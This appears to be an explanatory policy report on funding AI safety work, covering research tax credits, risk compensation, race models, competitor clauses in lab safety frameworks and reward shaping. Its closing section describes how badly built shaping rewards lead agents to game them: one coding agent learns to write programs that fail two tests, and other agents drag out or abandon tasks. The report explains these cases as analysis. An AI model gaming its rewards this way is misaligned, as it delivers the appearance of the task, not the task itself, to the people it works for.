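GAO's *Review of Studies of the Effectiveness of the Research Tax Credit* (1996) summarises the early evidence. Using tax records, GAO had estimated in 1989 that the credit was worth 3 to 5 cents per extra dollar of research between 1981 and 1985, which agrees with the arithmetic. It combined this figure with estimates of the price elasticity of research (the percentage by which spending rises when its price falls by 1%), most of which were between 0.2 and 0.5. GAO concluded that the credit had cost $7 billion in tax revenue and produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research, or 15 to 36 cents per dollar of lost revenue.

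Other early studies reached similar conclusions. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed company officials and estimated that the extra research prompted by the credit was worth about a third of the tax revenue lost. Robert Eisner and two colleagues compared research that qualified for the credit with research that did not, and found no positive effect on research growth in 1981 and 1982. Many companies told GAO that the credit had not led them to do more research. Companies whose research was already growing could claim the credit for that growth, which helps explain why the credit added so little research for its cost.

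In 1989 Congress changed the baseline so that an extra dollar of research no longer reduced a company's later credits. The new baseline was the company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. The credit rate was by then 20%. But the ratio became less accurate every year. GAO found that by 2005, 71% of claimants had calculated baselines below the minimum, which was half of current spending, so the minimum applied instead. This halved their incentive to do more research, and more than half of the credit they earned still went to research they would have done anyway. A sales-based baseline could also become too high for an AI developer, because a tenfold rise in revenue would raise the baseline tenfold.

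An alternative credit introduced in 2006 brought back a moving baseline in a milder form. It pays 14% of research spending above half of the average for the previous three years, so an extra dollar raises the baseline by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years. The same arithmetic gives an effective rate of 0.14 × (1 − 0.829/2), or 8.2%. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), puts it at about 8%. CRS concludes that the two credits together target new research no better than a flat credit would.

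According to CRS, earlier studies of how strongly companies respond to the credit found an elasticity of about 1, while recent ones find 2 to 4. The elasticity matters more than any detail of the baseline. GAO calculated that each dollar of credit in 2005 would have produced about $0.80 of research at an elasticity of 0.5, but about $3.00 at an elasticity of 2.

In the running example, halving the price of care doubles the developer's spending, an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.35, the same subsidy would raise spending to $44.2 million, and the state would pay $22.1 million for $9.5 million of new effort. At an elasticity of 2, the state would pay $69.3 million for $104 million of new effort. Nobody knows which figure fits AI safety work. The supply of experienced safety researchers is limited, so some of the extra money might only raise their salaries. The recent estimates may also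 include ordinary work that companies began to call research once there was a credit for it.

GAO was cautious for a similar reason. Of the eight newer studies it reviewed in 1996, half supported the claim that a dollar of credit produced at least a dollar of research. But all eight relied on public data instead of tax returns, and GAO concluded that the true effect could be much smaller or much larger.

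### Why a subsidy can increase total risk

A tax and a subsidy can give a developer the same reason to be careful but have opposite effects on market entry. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates pointed out this difference in pollution control.

The earlier charge of $10 million per percentage point of accident risk led the developer to spend $69.3 million on safety, which cut the risk to 2.5%. A subsidy of $10 million for each point by which the developer brings its risk below 10% would lead it to spend the same amount. But the developer pays $25 million under the charge and receives $75 million under the subsidy. The subsidy is therefore equivalent to the charge plus a flat payment of $100 million, which affects whether developers enter the market.

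Suppose five developers face the same risks as the developer in the running example but have gross profits of $300 million, $100 million, $60 million, $40 million and $30 million. Each releases one model if doing so is profitable.

| Policy | Risk per model | Models released | Total expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2 | 1,000 |
| Charge of $10 million per point of risk | 2.5% | 1 | 250 |
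| $10 million for each point below 10% | 2.5% | 5 | 1,250 |
| Half of all safety costs | 2.5% | 3 | 750 |
| Half of safety spending above $34.7 million | 2.5% | 2 | 500 |

Every policy halves the risk of each model. But paying developers for each percentage point of risk below 10% also attracts three that would otherwise have stayed out, so total expected harm rises by a quarter. Paying half of all safety costs attracts only one of those three, and total expected harm falls.

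The government can keep the incentive without drawing extra developers into the market by paying less for care that developers would take anyway. If it pays only for each percentage point below 5%, the three least profitable developers stay out. It could also combine the original subsidy with a flat licence fee of $100 million, which would have the same effect as the charge.

This matters more when the subsidy is large relative to the cost of entry. A credit of a few million dollars is unlikely to persuade a company to build a frontier model that costs billions. It could easily persuade a small company to adapt an existing model, and there are far more companies of that kind.

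### Calling capability work safety work

A subsidy for safety also rewards a developer for describing other work as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, can make it safer and easier to sell. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

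Suppose the state pays half of a developer's safety spending above a baseline, and the developer relabels $20 million of capability work as safety work. It collects $10 million without changing anything it does. A well-chosen baseline does not prevent this, because the relabelled work looks like new effort. If auditors catch a quarter of false claims, refusing the subsidy in those cases is not enough to make the relabelling unprofitable. The state would also have to impose a penalty of more than $30 million.

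The research credit shows how hard the line is to enforce. GAO reported in 2009 that tax examiners who reviewed large companies' claims for 2000 to 2003 recommended changes that would have cut each year's total by between 16.5% and 27.1%. Some companies may have stretched the rules, but both sides agreed that the law was sometimes unclear. This uncertainty also weakens the incentive for honest companies, because they cannot count on the credit when they plan their research.

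Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, considers relabelling the most serious objection to safety subsidies. Arbel (2026) replies in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that subsidies would speed up capability research, but not to the fear of waste, because a company can profit from relabelling work it was going to do anyway. Arbel and a co-author propose attestation and audits to deal with this.

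If chips are scarce, a subsidy that increases safety research may also reduce the computing power available for customers or for capability research. In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level. A simple credit leaves this choice to the developer, which will probably take the computing power from whichever use earns it the least.

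### Research that rivals can copy

The economic case for subsidies is strongest when safety research helps companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a new technique costs $10 million to develop and would prevent $6 million of expected harm at each of five developers. It is worth $30 million to society, but no developer would fund it alone, even if courts made each one pay for all the harm its own model caused, because liability does not reward a developer for making a rival's model safer. A grant of slightly more than $4 million, on the condition that the developer share the technique, would be enough to get it developed.

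CRS reports that most estimates put the return to society from research in general at two to four times the return to the company that does it. Trout adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront fixed costs, and considers public grants essential. Trout also suggests that a mutual insurer owned by the developers could fund research for all of them.

But public research can displace private research, just as a provider's safety work displaces its customers' safety work in Tsoy's model. Suppose a public laboratory does $20 million of safety testing that the developer in the running example would otherwise have done. The developer cuts its own spending from $34.7 million to $14.7 million, and the risk stays at 5%. If the laboratory does $50 million of testing, the developer stops spending and the risk falls to 3.7%, but total safety spending rises by only $15.3 million.

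The result is much better if public research makes the developer's own work more effective. If a new public tool doubled the effect of every dollar spent on safety, the developer would still spend $34.7 million, and the risk would fall to 2.5%. Public money should therefore go first to basic methods that companies would not develop themselves, and last to routine tests of their products. These two kinds of work are not always easy to tell apart in advance, and there is little evidence on how much AI companies reduce their own safety research when others do it.

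### The political case

Penalties may be better in theory but politically infeasible. Arbel wrote in April 2026 that mandates had little political support in the United States, whereas tax credits and purchasing preferences neither slow developers down nor impose compliance costs on them. The three frontier AI proposals now before Congress weaken this argument somewhat.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. This would help a tax on risky AI as much as it helps subsidies. A tax would also raise money for oversight, whereas a credit needs funding. Subsidies are easier to pass mainly because the companies that receive them have no reason to object.

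Subsidies can also be used where penalties are hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A government can pay for work to prevent such harm without waiting for it to occur or proving who caused it.

### Current proposals

In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a tax credit for safety research. Arbel proposes a "usage credit" for customers who buy certified AI services and an "AI Safety Charter" that would give safer companies priority in government purchasing. The table compares these ideas with ordinary research grants.

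| Proposal | What the state would pay for | Baseline | Who would verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's research credit | Published research in eight areas | The developer's spending in the previous year | The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
| Arbel's usage credit | Purchases of certified AI services | The certification standard | A certifier, not yet chosen |
| Arbel's AI Safety Charter | Purchasing priority, faster security clearances and access to government data | "Safety leadership", not yet defined | Not yet decided |
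| Public grants | Research projects | What companies would have funded anyway | The agency that awards the grants |

ARI's credit would pay 25% of qualifying research, which "must exceed previous year's baseline spending". This condition is ambiguous. If it means that the credit covers only the increase over the previous year, an extra dollar of research earns the developer 25 cents now but reduces the next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 10% discount rate, the effective rate is 2.3%, even lower than in 1981. The developer in the running example would then spend only $1.1 million more on safety.

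The effect is much larger if the condition only decides who qualifies and the credit then covers all of the year's safety research. The developer would raise its spending from $34.7 million to $49.0 million, and the risk would fall to 3.7%. The state would pay $12.3 million a year, including $8.7 million for existing work. But the developer would lose the whole credit in any year when it spent less than the year before, so it would have a reason to spread a large one-off project over several years. A flat credit of the same size would avoid that problem.

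The eight areas include protection against attacks and research on alignment, but also data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much ordinary product design. The IRS can check that a company paid its researchers but is less able to judge whether they made a model safer, although ARI would let it consult technical agencies. Publication would help outsiders check the work and would spread the benefits to rivals, but it also makes the credit less attractive for the most valuable discoveries. If a technique cost $10 million to develop and keeping it secret were worth $5 million in sales, a credit of $2.5 million would not persuade the developer to publish.

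A tax credit is worth less to a company with no profits to tax. In 2005, companies could not immediately use 44% of the research credits they earned, according to GAO. An AI developer that was losing money would value a refundable credit or a grant more, and it may also be most tempted to cut spending on safety.

Arbel's usage credit would reward the results of safety work, not spending on it, so a developer would gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety if the certifier's tests were good. But like any minimum standard, it would not reward care beyond what certification requires. Suppose certification requires $100 million of safety spending, which would lower the payoff of the developer in the running example by $28.9 million. If customers spend $400 million on its model, a 10% credit is worth $40 million. The developer will seek certification if it can capture more than $28.9 million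 of that through higher prices, but not if customers keep half of it and buy no more than before. If the standard requires only $30 million of spending, which the developer would do anyway, the whole $40 million is wasted.

The usage credit has the advantage of reaching foreign developers that want American customers. It would also make certified AI cheaper to use, so people would use it more. The extra use is harmless only if the certified models are safe enough.

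Purchasing priority works much the same way, but only for developers that want government contracts. It also risks rewarding companies that were already safe. Arbel cites a voluntary programme for American workplaces. Members receive a flag and a public listing, and their injury rates are about 50% below their industry average. Since safer workplaces can meet the programme's standards more easily, that figure does not show how much safer the programme made them. An evaluation would have to compare the change in members' injury rates after they joined with the change at similar workplaces that did not join.

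*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader plan that combines a research credit and customer incentives with the power to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. If a developer stood to lose $500 million of past tax benefits after an accident, it would raise its safety spending from $34.7 million to $54.9 million, even without a subsidy for the extra work. The state would pay nothing for safety work the developer would have done anyway, and the developer could not profit by relabelling its research. But losing the benefits would amount to a $500 million fine for the developer, so the plan would probably meet the same political resistance as other penalties.

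## How developers and rivals respond when AI becomes safer

Effective safety research makes every system that uses it less dangerous. A developer may then decide it is safe enough to build a more capable system or release it more widely, which brings back some of the danger. Economists call this risk compensation. The developer keeps its safety budget but builds a more dangerous model. This differs from cases where public research displaces private safety work, or where subsidies draw new developers into the market.

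### A lab that chooses capability afresh

The economist Philip Trammell works through a simple case in *Notes on Risk Compensation* (2024). People outside an AI lab do an amount *S* of safety work. The lab then chooses *C*, which measures how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

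e^(−C/S).

The lab's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where *k* measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

One more unit of capability raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/S. The lab stops adding capability when these proportions are equal, so C = S − k. If S is less than k, it deploys nothing. When it deploys, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

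When *k* is zero, the chance of survival is always 1/e, or about 37%, however much safety work outsiders do. When *k* is 10, safety work makes survival less likely. The last column of the table shows the results when capability is also limited to 30.

| Safety work | Capability without a limit | Survival without a limit | Survival if capability cannot exceed 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
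| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 69% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 90% |

When *S* is 20, another unit of capability removes about 5% of the lab's remaining chance of survival. When *S* is 40, it removes about 2.5%. Safety work has halved the loss from each additional unit, and the lab responds by choosing three times as much capability. Trammell compares this to better technology for growing carrots, which makes carrots cheaper and leads shoppers to buy more carrots (capability) but not necessarily more potatoes (survival).

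The lab is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 10 to 12.1 to 18.9 as safety work increases from 10 to 20 to 40. The losers are people who value the world without AI more than the lab does. For someone who gets the same benefit from capability but whose *k* is 100, the expected payoff falls from 100 to 66.7 to 61.4.

The sign of *k* matters more than the exact form of the survival curve. If survival is 1 − C²/S and *k* is zero, the lab again cancels out all the safety work, and survival stays at two-thirds. If *k* were negative, meaning that people at the lab thought life without AI was worse than the catastrophe, they would start out reckless, and safety work would improve the odds of survival. With *k* at −10, survival rises from 22% to 29% as *S* goes from 20 to 40.

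### When most of the harm falls on other people

Trammell's lab suffers from its own catastrophe, while the developer in the running example bears only $1 billion of a $10 billion accident. Suppose this developer could build a more powerful version of its model that earns $30 million more but has twice the accident risk at every level of safety spending. An accident with this version does $40 billion of harm, of which the developer still bears $1 billion. A public laboratory then releases a tool that doubles the effect of every dollar of safety spending.

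| Version | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident risk | Developer's payoff ($ million) | Total expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without the tool | 34.7 | 5% | 215.3 | 500 |
| Powerful, without the tool | 69.3 | 5% | 210.7 | 2,000 |
| Original, with the tool | 34.7 | 2.5% | 240.3 | 250 |
| Powerful, with the tool | 52.0 | 2.5% | 253.0 | 1,000 |

The tool leads the developer to build the powerful version instead of the original. It therefore halves the risk of an accident but doubles the expected harm, so anyone who tracked only the accident rate would consider it a success.

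Liability would prevent this. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would earn $182.8 million from the original version with the tool and $160.8 million from the powerful one. So it would keep the original, and the public would get the full benefit of the research.

### Safety work that the developer does not offset

The result depends on safety work making *additional* capability less risky. Suppose deploying any system, however weak, adds a separate 10% chance of catastrophe, and new research cuts this to 1%. The research multiplies the payoff from every level of capability by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. With *S* at 20 and *k* at 10, the lab still chooses a capability of 10, and survival rises from 55% to 60%.

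Even this kind of research can change the decision to deploy. If the separate risk starts at 20%, the lab expects a payoff of 9.7 from deploying and 10 from staying out, so it stays out. Research that cuts the risk to 10% raises the expected payoff from deploying to 10.9. The lab then deploys, and the chance of survival falls from 100% to 55%.

Trammell suggests looking for work that makes medium-capability systems safer without doing as much for the more capable systems that labs are holding back. The drawback is that the most capable systems may also need safety work the most.

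A limit on useful capability also changes the result, as the table's last column shows. Once the lab reaches a capability of 30, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so further safety work raises survival. Aviation seems to have followed this path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer total crashes. Making aircraft safe enough for ordinary passengers increased the number of crashes, and later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight.

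A legal limit can do the same thing earlier. If the law caps capability at 10, doubling safety work from 20 to 40 raises survival from 61% to 78%. Without the cap, the same doubling lowers survival to 47%. This supports combining safety subsidies with capability limits, like those the SAFE AI Act would allow.

A delay in the lab's response also helps. If the lab needs two years to build a more capable system, the chance of surviving a deployment is 78% during those years and drops to 47% only afterwards. But the delay also means that a researcher who sees no change in what labs deploy a month after publishing a safety technique has learned very little about its long-run effect.

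Some work makes a lab more careful without making its system any safer. If *S* is 20 but the lab believes it is 40, the lab chooses a capability of 30, and the true chance of survival is only 22%. If an evaluation corrects the mistake, the lab lowers capability to 10 and the chance of survival rises to 61%. The same evaluation would make an overly pessimistic lab less careful. A lab that believed *S* was 10 would deploy nothing until the evaluation corrected its estimate.

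### Are developers holding back at all?

Risk compensation can occur only if fear of accidents is slowing the developer down. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that it is slowing AI developers. If they are already going as fast as they can, the commenter argued, safety work can't speed them up and is "purely good in the straightforward way". The commenter thought that developers might show more restraint in the future, but that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

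Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but expected it to grow once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Compensation would then become stronger, though Trammell did not claim to know how large the effect would be for AI.

At least one developer is now showing some restraint. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

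Safety work could shorten these delays. If a new tool let researchers understand a model in five days, Anthropic would have less reason to wait fourteen. A fixed legal wait would prevent that response, as a cap on capability would. But six weeks is a short delay, and one company's decision is weak evidence about the others, so the commenter's objection probably still holds for much of the industry.

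### Seat belts and racing cars

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving more dangerously, almost completely offsetting the benefits. doc.surf's *Risk compensation* notes that a later reanalysis found numerous errors, and that Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates from before the rules.

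Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, also contradicts Peltzman. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the federal road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

Racing drivers appear to behave differently. Trammell cites studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010), and says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong there.

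These findings are compatible if people offset safety improvements more when they have more to gain from taking risks. Someone driving to work saves a few minutes by speeding, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Airline passengers gain even less from reckless flying. Frontier AI looks more like racing, because a small lead can be very valuable. But racing drivers risk their own lives, which gives them a strong reason to hold back until their cars become safer. An AI developer that expects other people to bear most of the harm has less reason to be cautious in the first place, so it has less caution to abandon when AI becomes safer.

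A study that finds no compensation may also have ended too soon, since drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and speed limits take time to change. Trammell adds a thought experiment in which the law bans seat belts and requires metal spikes on steering wheels. People would obviously drive more carefully, so the effect must exist at some level of danger, though its size remains uncertain.

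One way to measure how much changes in behaviour offset a safety improvement is to compare the improvement engineers predict with the actual one, as Science Serving Society does in a chapter on driver behaviour. If engineers expect a new guardrail to prevent 10% of deaths and it prevents 6%, drivers have offset 40% of the benefit. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to predict how much a safety technique reduces harm at fixed capability, then collect data on what developers released afterwards. Nobody has yet made this comparison for frontier models.

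### When developers race

A developer with rivals has another reason to give up safety, because taking more precautions may make it lose the race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

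A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team builds the safe AI, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same precautions, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, two things happen:

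- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *se*, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the two effects are equal, so

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if that is smaller. With five teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, each team chooses precautions of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The same reasoning shows what happens to safety research from outside. Suppose it removes a share *g* of the remaining risk at every level of precautions, so that the winner's AI is safe with probability g + (1 − g)s. Cutting precautions by ε now costs a team only (1 − g)ε/n, so the teams cut further. They stop when the chance of a safe AI has fallen to

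(1 − g)μ/(en),

or when they have no precautions left.

| Share of risk that research removes | Precautions the teams choose | Chance of a safe AI if precautions stayed at 0.4 | Actual chance of a safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 46% | 36% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 52% | 32% |
| 40% | 0 | 64% | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 76% | 60% |
| 80% | 0 | 88% | 80% |

In this example, a small improvement in safety research makes the world more dangerous, because the competing teams respond by giving up more safety than the research adds. Research that removes 40% of the risk only returns the total risk to where it started. Removing more than that makes the world safer, because the teams have already given up as much safety as they can.

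Changing the reasons for the race works better. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, precautions rise to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%. If mergers reduce five teams to two, both take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

In the model, information can also make the race more dangerous. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 72% if each team learns its own capability, and is 67% if every team knows everyone's. Evaluations that reveal a system's dangers may therefore make developers more careful, while published capability scores may make a close race worse. The model leaves out that openness also lets rivals check whether everyone is keeping an agreement.

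Safety improvements can also backfire in other race models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, considers states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. When states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer encourages them to start, which can weaken or reverse the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if that risk is low but not if it is high. Research that lowers a high risk might therefore remove their reason to slow down.

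All of these models assume that competitors pay attention to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts doubt on that. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended much more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. If developers behave the same way, they won't offset a safety improvement by taking more risks, but they won't slow down when warned of higher risk either. The participants faced no real catastrophe, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

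The effect of subsidies also depends on which developer receives them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. Cheaper computing makes AI safer only if safety improves faster with it than performance does. If one developer cares much more about safety than the rest, subsidising that developer can be better than subsidising its rivals, though this depends on how the developers' risks combine. A large enough subsidy to one developer can also discourage others from competing dangerously.

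### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several AI companies' safety policies include a response to rivals. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, in which Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk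 and press the US government to act.

Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. Oddly, this means that if two companies release equally capable models, neither counts as critical, because an attacker denied one could use the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once a similar model is available without them. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it prevents few crimes. Safeguards also cost money and can drive customers away, although the companies don't give these reasons in their frameworks.

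Strict safeguards can increase total harm if they push users to a less safe model. Suppose a safer model and a less safe one have 50 million users each, and cause 1 and 5 units of harm per million users. Total harm is 300 units. If strict safeguards push 20 million users to the less safe model, total harm rises to 380. If the safer model's developer instead relaxes its safeguards until the model causes 2 units of harm per million users, and keeps all its users, total harm is 350. Relaxing the safeguards this much results in less harm than keeping them strict only if strict safeguards would drive away more than 12.5 million users.

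Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements reliably. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much its own change would add to the total risk. Rivals may keep their safeguards secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

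The company also has a financial interest in whether its rival is found to have been careless. If the developer in the running example had promised to spend $150 million on safety, that finding could free it to return to spending $34.7 million and gain $70.3 million.

Even an accurate assessment may not support relaxing. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- Criminals know about the rival's less protected model.
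- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, so a second such chatbot puts more people at risk.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 4.9%. One developer drops some safeguards, and its risk rises to 2%. The other four then relax theirs until each has a 1.9% risk, still slightly safer than the first. Each developer's change adds less than one percentage point, but the total risk reaches 9.2%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would keep the others safer than the least careful developer, but would still let them relax almost to its level.

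This can happen suddenly, when one company's decision frees all the others to follow, or so gradually that nobody notices. A company that relaxes its safeguards may also face greater legal liability, because its earlier precautions show that it knew about the danger. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine's precautions would have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable.

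Regulation does less to discourage developers from relaxing safeguards. A developer that relaxes them under a clause in its own safety framework has not departed from the framework, so California's fines would not apply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their protection against theft with that of open models, but it is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

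Companies have continued to revise these policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a separate appendix of commitments about competitors. In September, The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) still listed OpenAI's clause among the weaknesses of company policies. OpenAI published a new safety framework on November 18, so the clause's 2025 wording may no longer apply.

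Anthropic's rewritten policy also requires regular risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, these should be candid about a model's absolute risk even when the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer did this, a rise in risk from 4.9% to 9.2% would be much harder to miss. But the developer in the running example would still gain $70.3 million by relaxing its safeguards, unless publishing the higher risk cost it at least that much in lost customers, lawsuits or regulation.

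## Reward shaping: which added rewards change what a model learns

A developer that decides to make its model safer has to train it to behave safely, and much of this training uses rewards. Engineers can add a reward for safe behaviour, much as a government can add a subsidy. Only some of these added rewards change what the model learns, because others cancel out.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. An episode is one attempt at a task. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

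r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts out acting at random may hardly ever get there. Engineers therefore add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can easily encourage the wrong behavior. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth.

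### A bonus that cancels over the whole episode

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of added reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state s′, it receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these extras add up to

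[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode lasts *T* steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. The agent does not choose its starting point, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The added reward is a level effect, like the part of a Groves payment that does not depend on the participant's own report.

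Suppose an agent starts three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to 1 for a state one step from the goal, 0.9 for two steps and 0.81 for three. The agent can walk straight to the goal, or it can step forward, step back and then walk to the goal.

| | Direct route, 3 steps | Detour, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return from the task | 0.810 | 0.656 |
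| Total added reward | −0.810 | −0.810 |
| Shaped return | 0 | −0.154 |

The direct route is better by 0.154 with or without the added reward. But the shaped agent loses 0.171 as soon as it steps back, while the unshaped agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal. Shaping gives the agent feedback sooner after a mistake without changing which actions are mistakes.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards, no other form of added reward is certain to leave the best policy unchanged.

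### Why the end of an episode matters

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the potential has to be zero when an episode ends. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters it and gives it back on the next step. At the end there is no next step, so the agent would keep any nonzero potential from the final state.

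Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for a program that passes all ten tests and nothing otherwise. It can attempt a full solution, which succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise passes no tests, or write a partial one that always passes eight. The attempt has an expected return of 0.3 and the partial solution has a return of zero. Now suppose the potential is 0.1 for each test passed, γ is 1, and the potential isn't reset to zero at the end. The attempt is then worth 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6 and the partial solution 0.8, so the agent learns to write programs that fail two tests. If the potential is reset to zero at the end, the values return to 0.3 and zero.

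Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change what an agent learns. A bonus of 0.1 per step has no effect if all episodes have the same length. But suppose the agent decides how long to take, success gives a reward of 1, and γ is 1. Succeeding in 5 steps then earns 1.5 in total, while succeeding in 20 steps earns 3.0, so the agent learns to take longer. If each step instead carries a penalty of 0.1, succeeding in 20 steps earns −1.0, while giving up after one step earns −0.1, so the agent learns to abandon long tasks.

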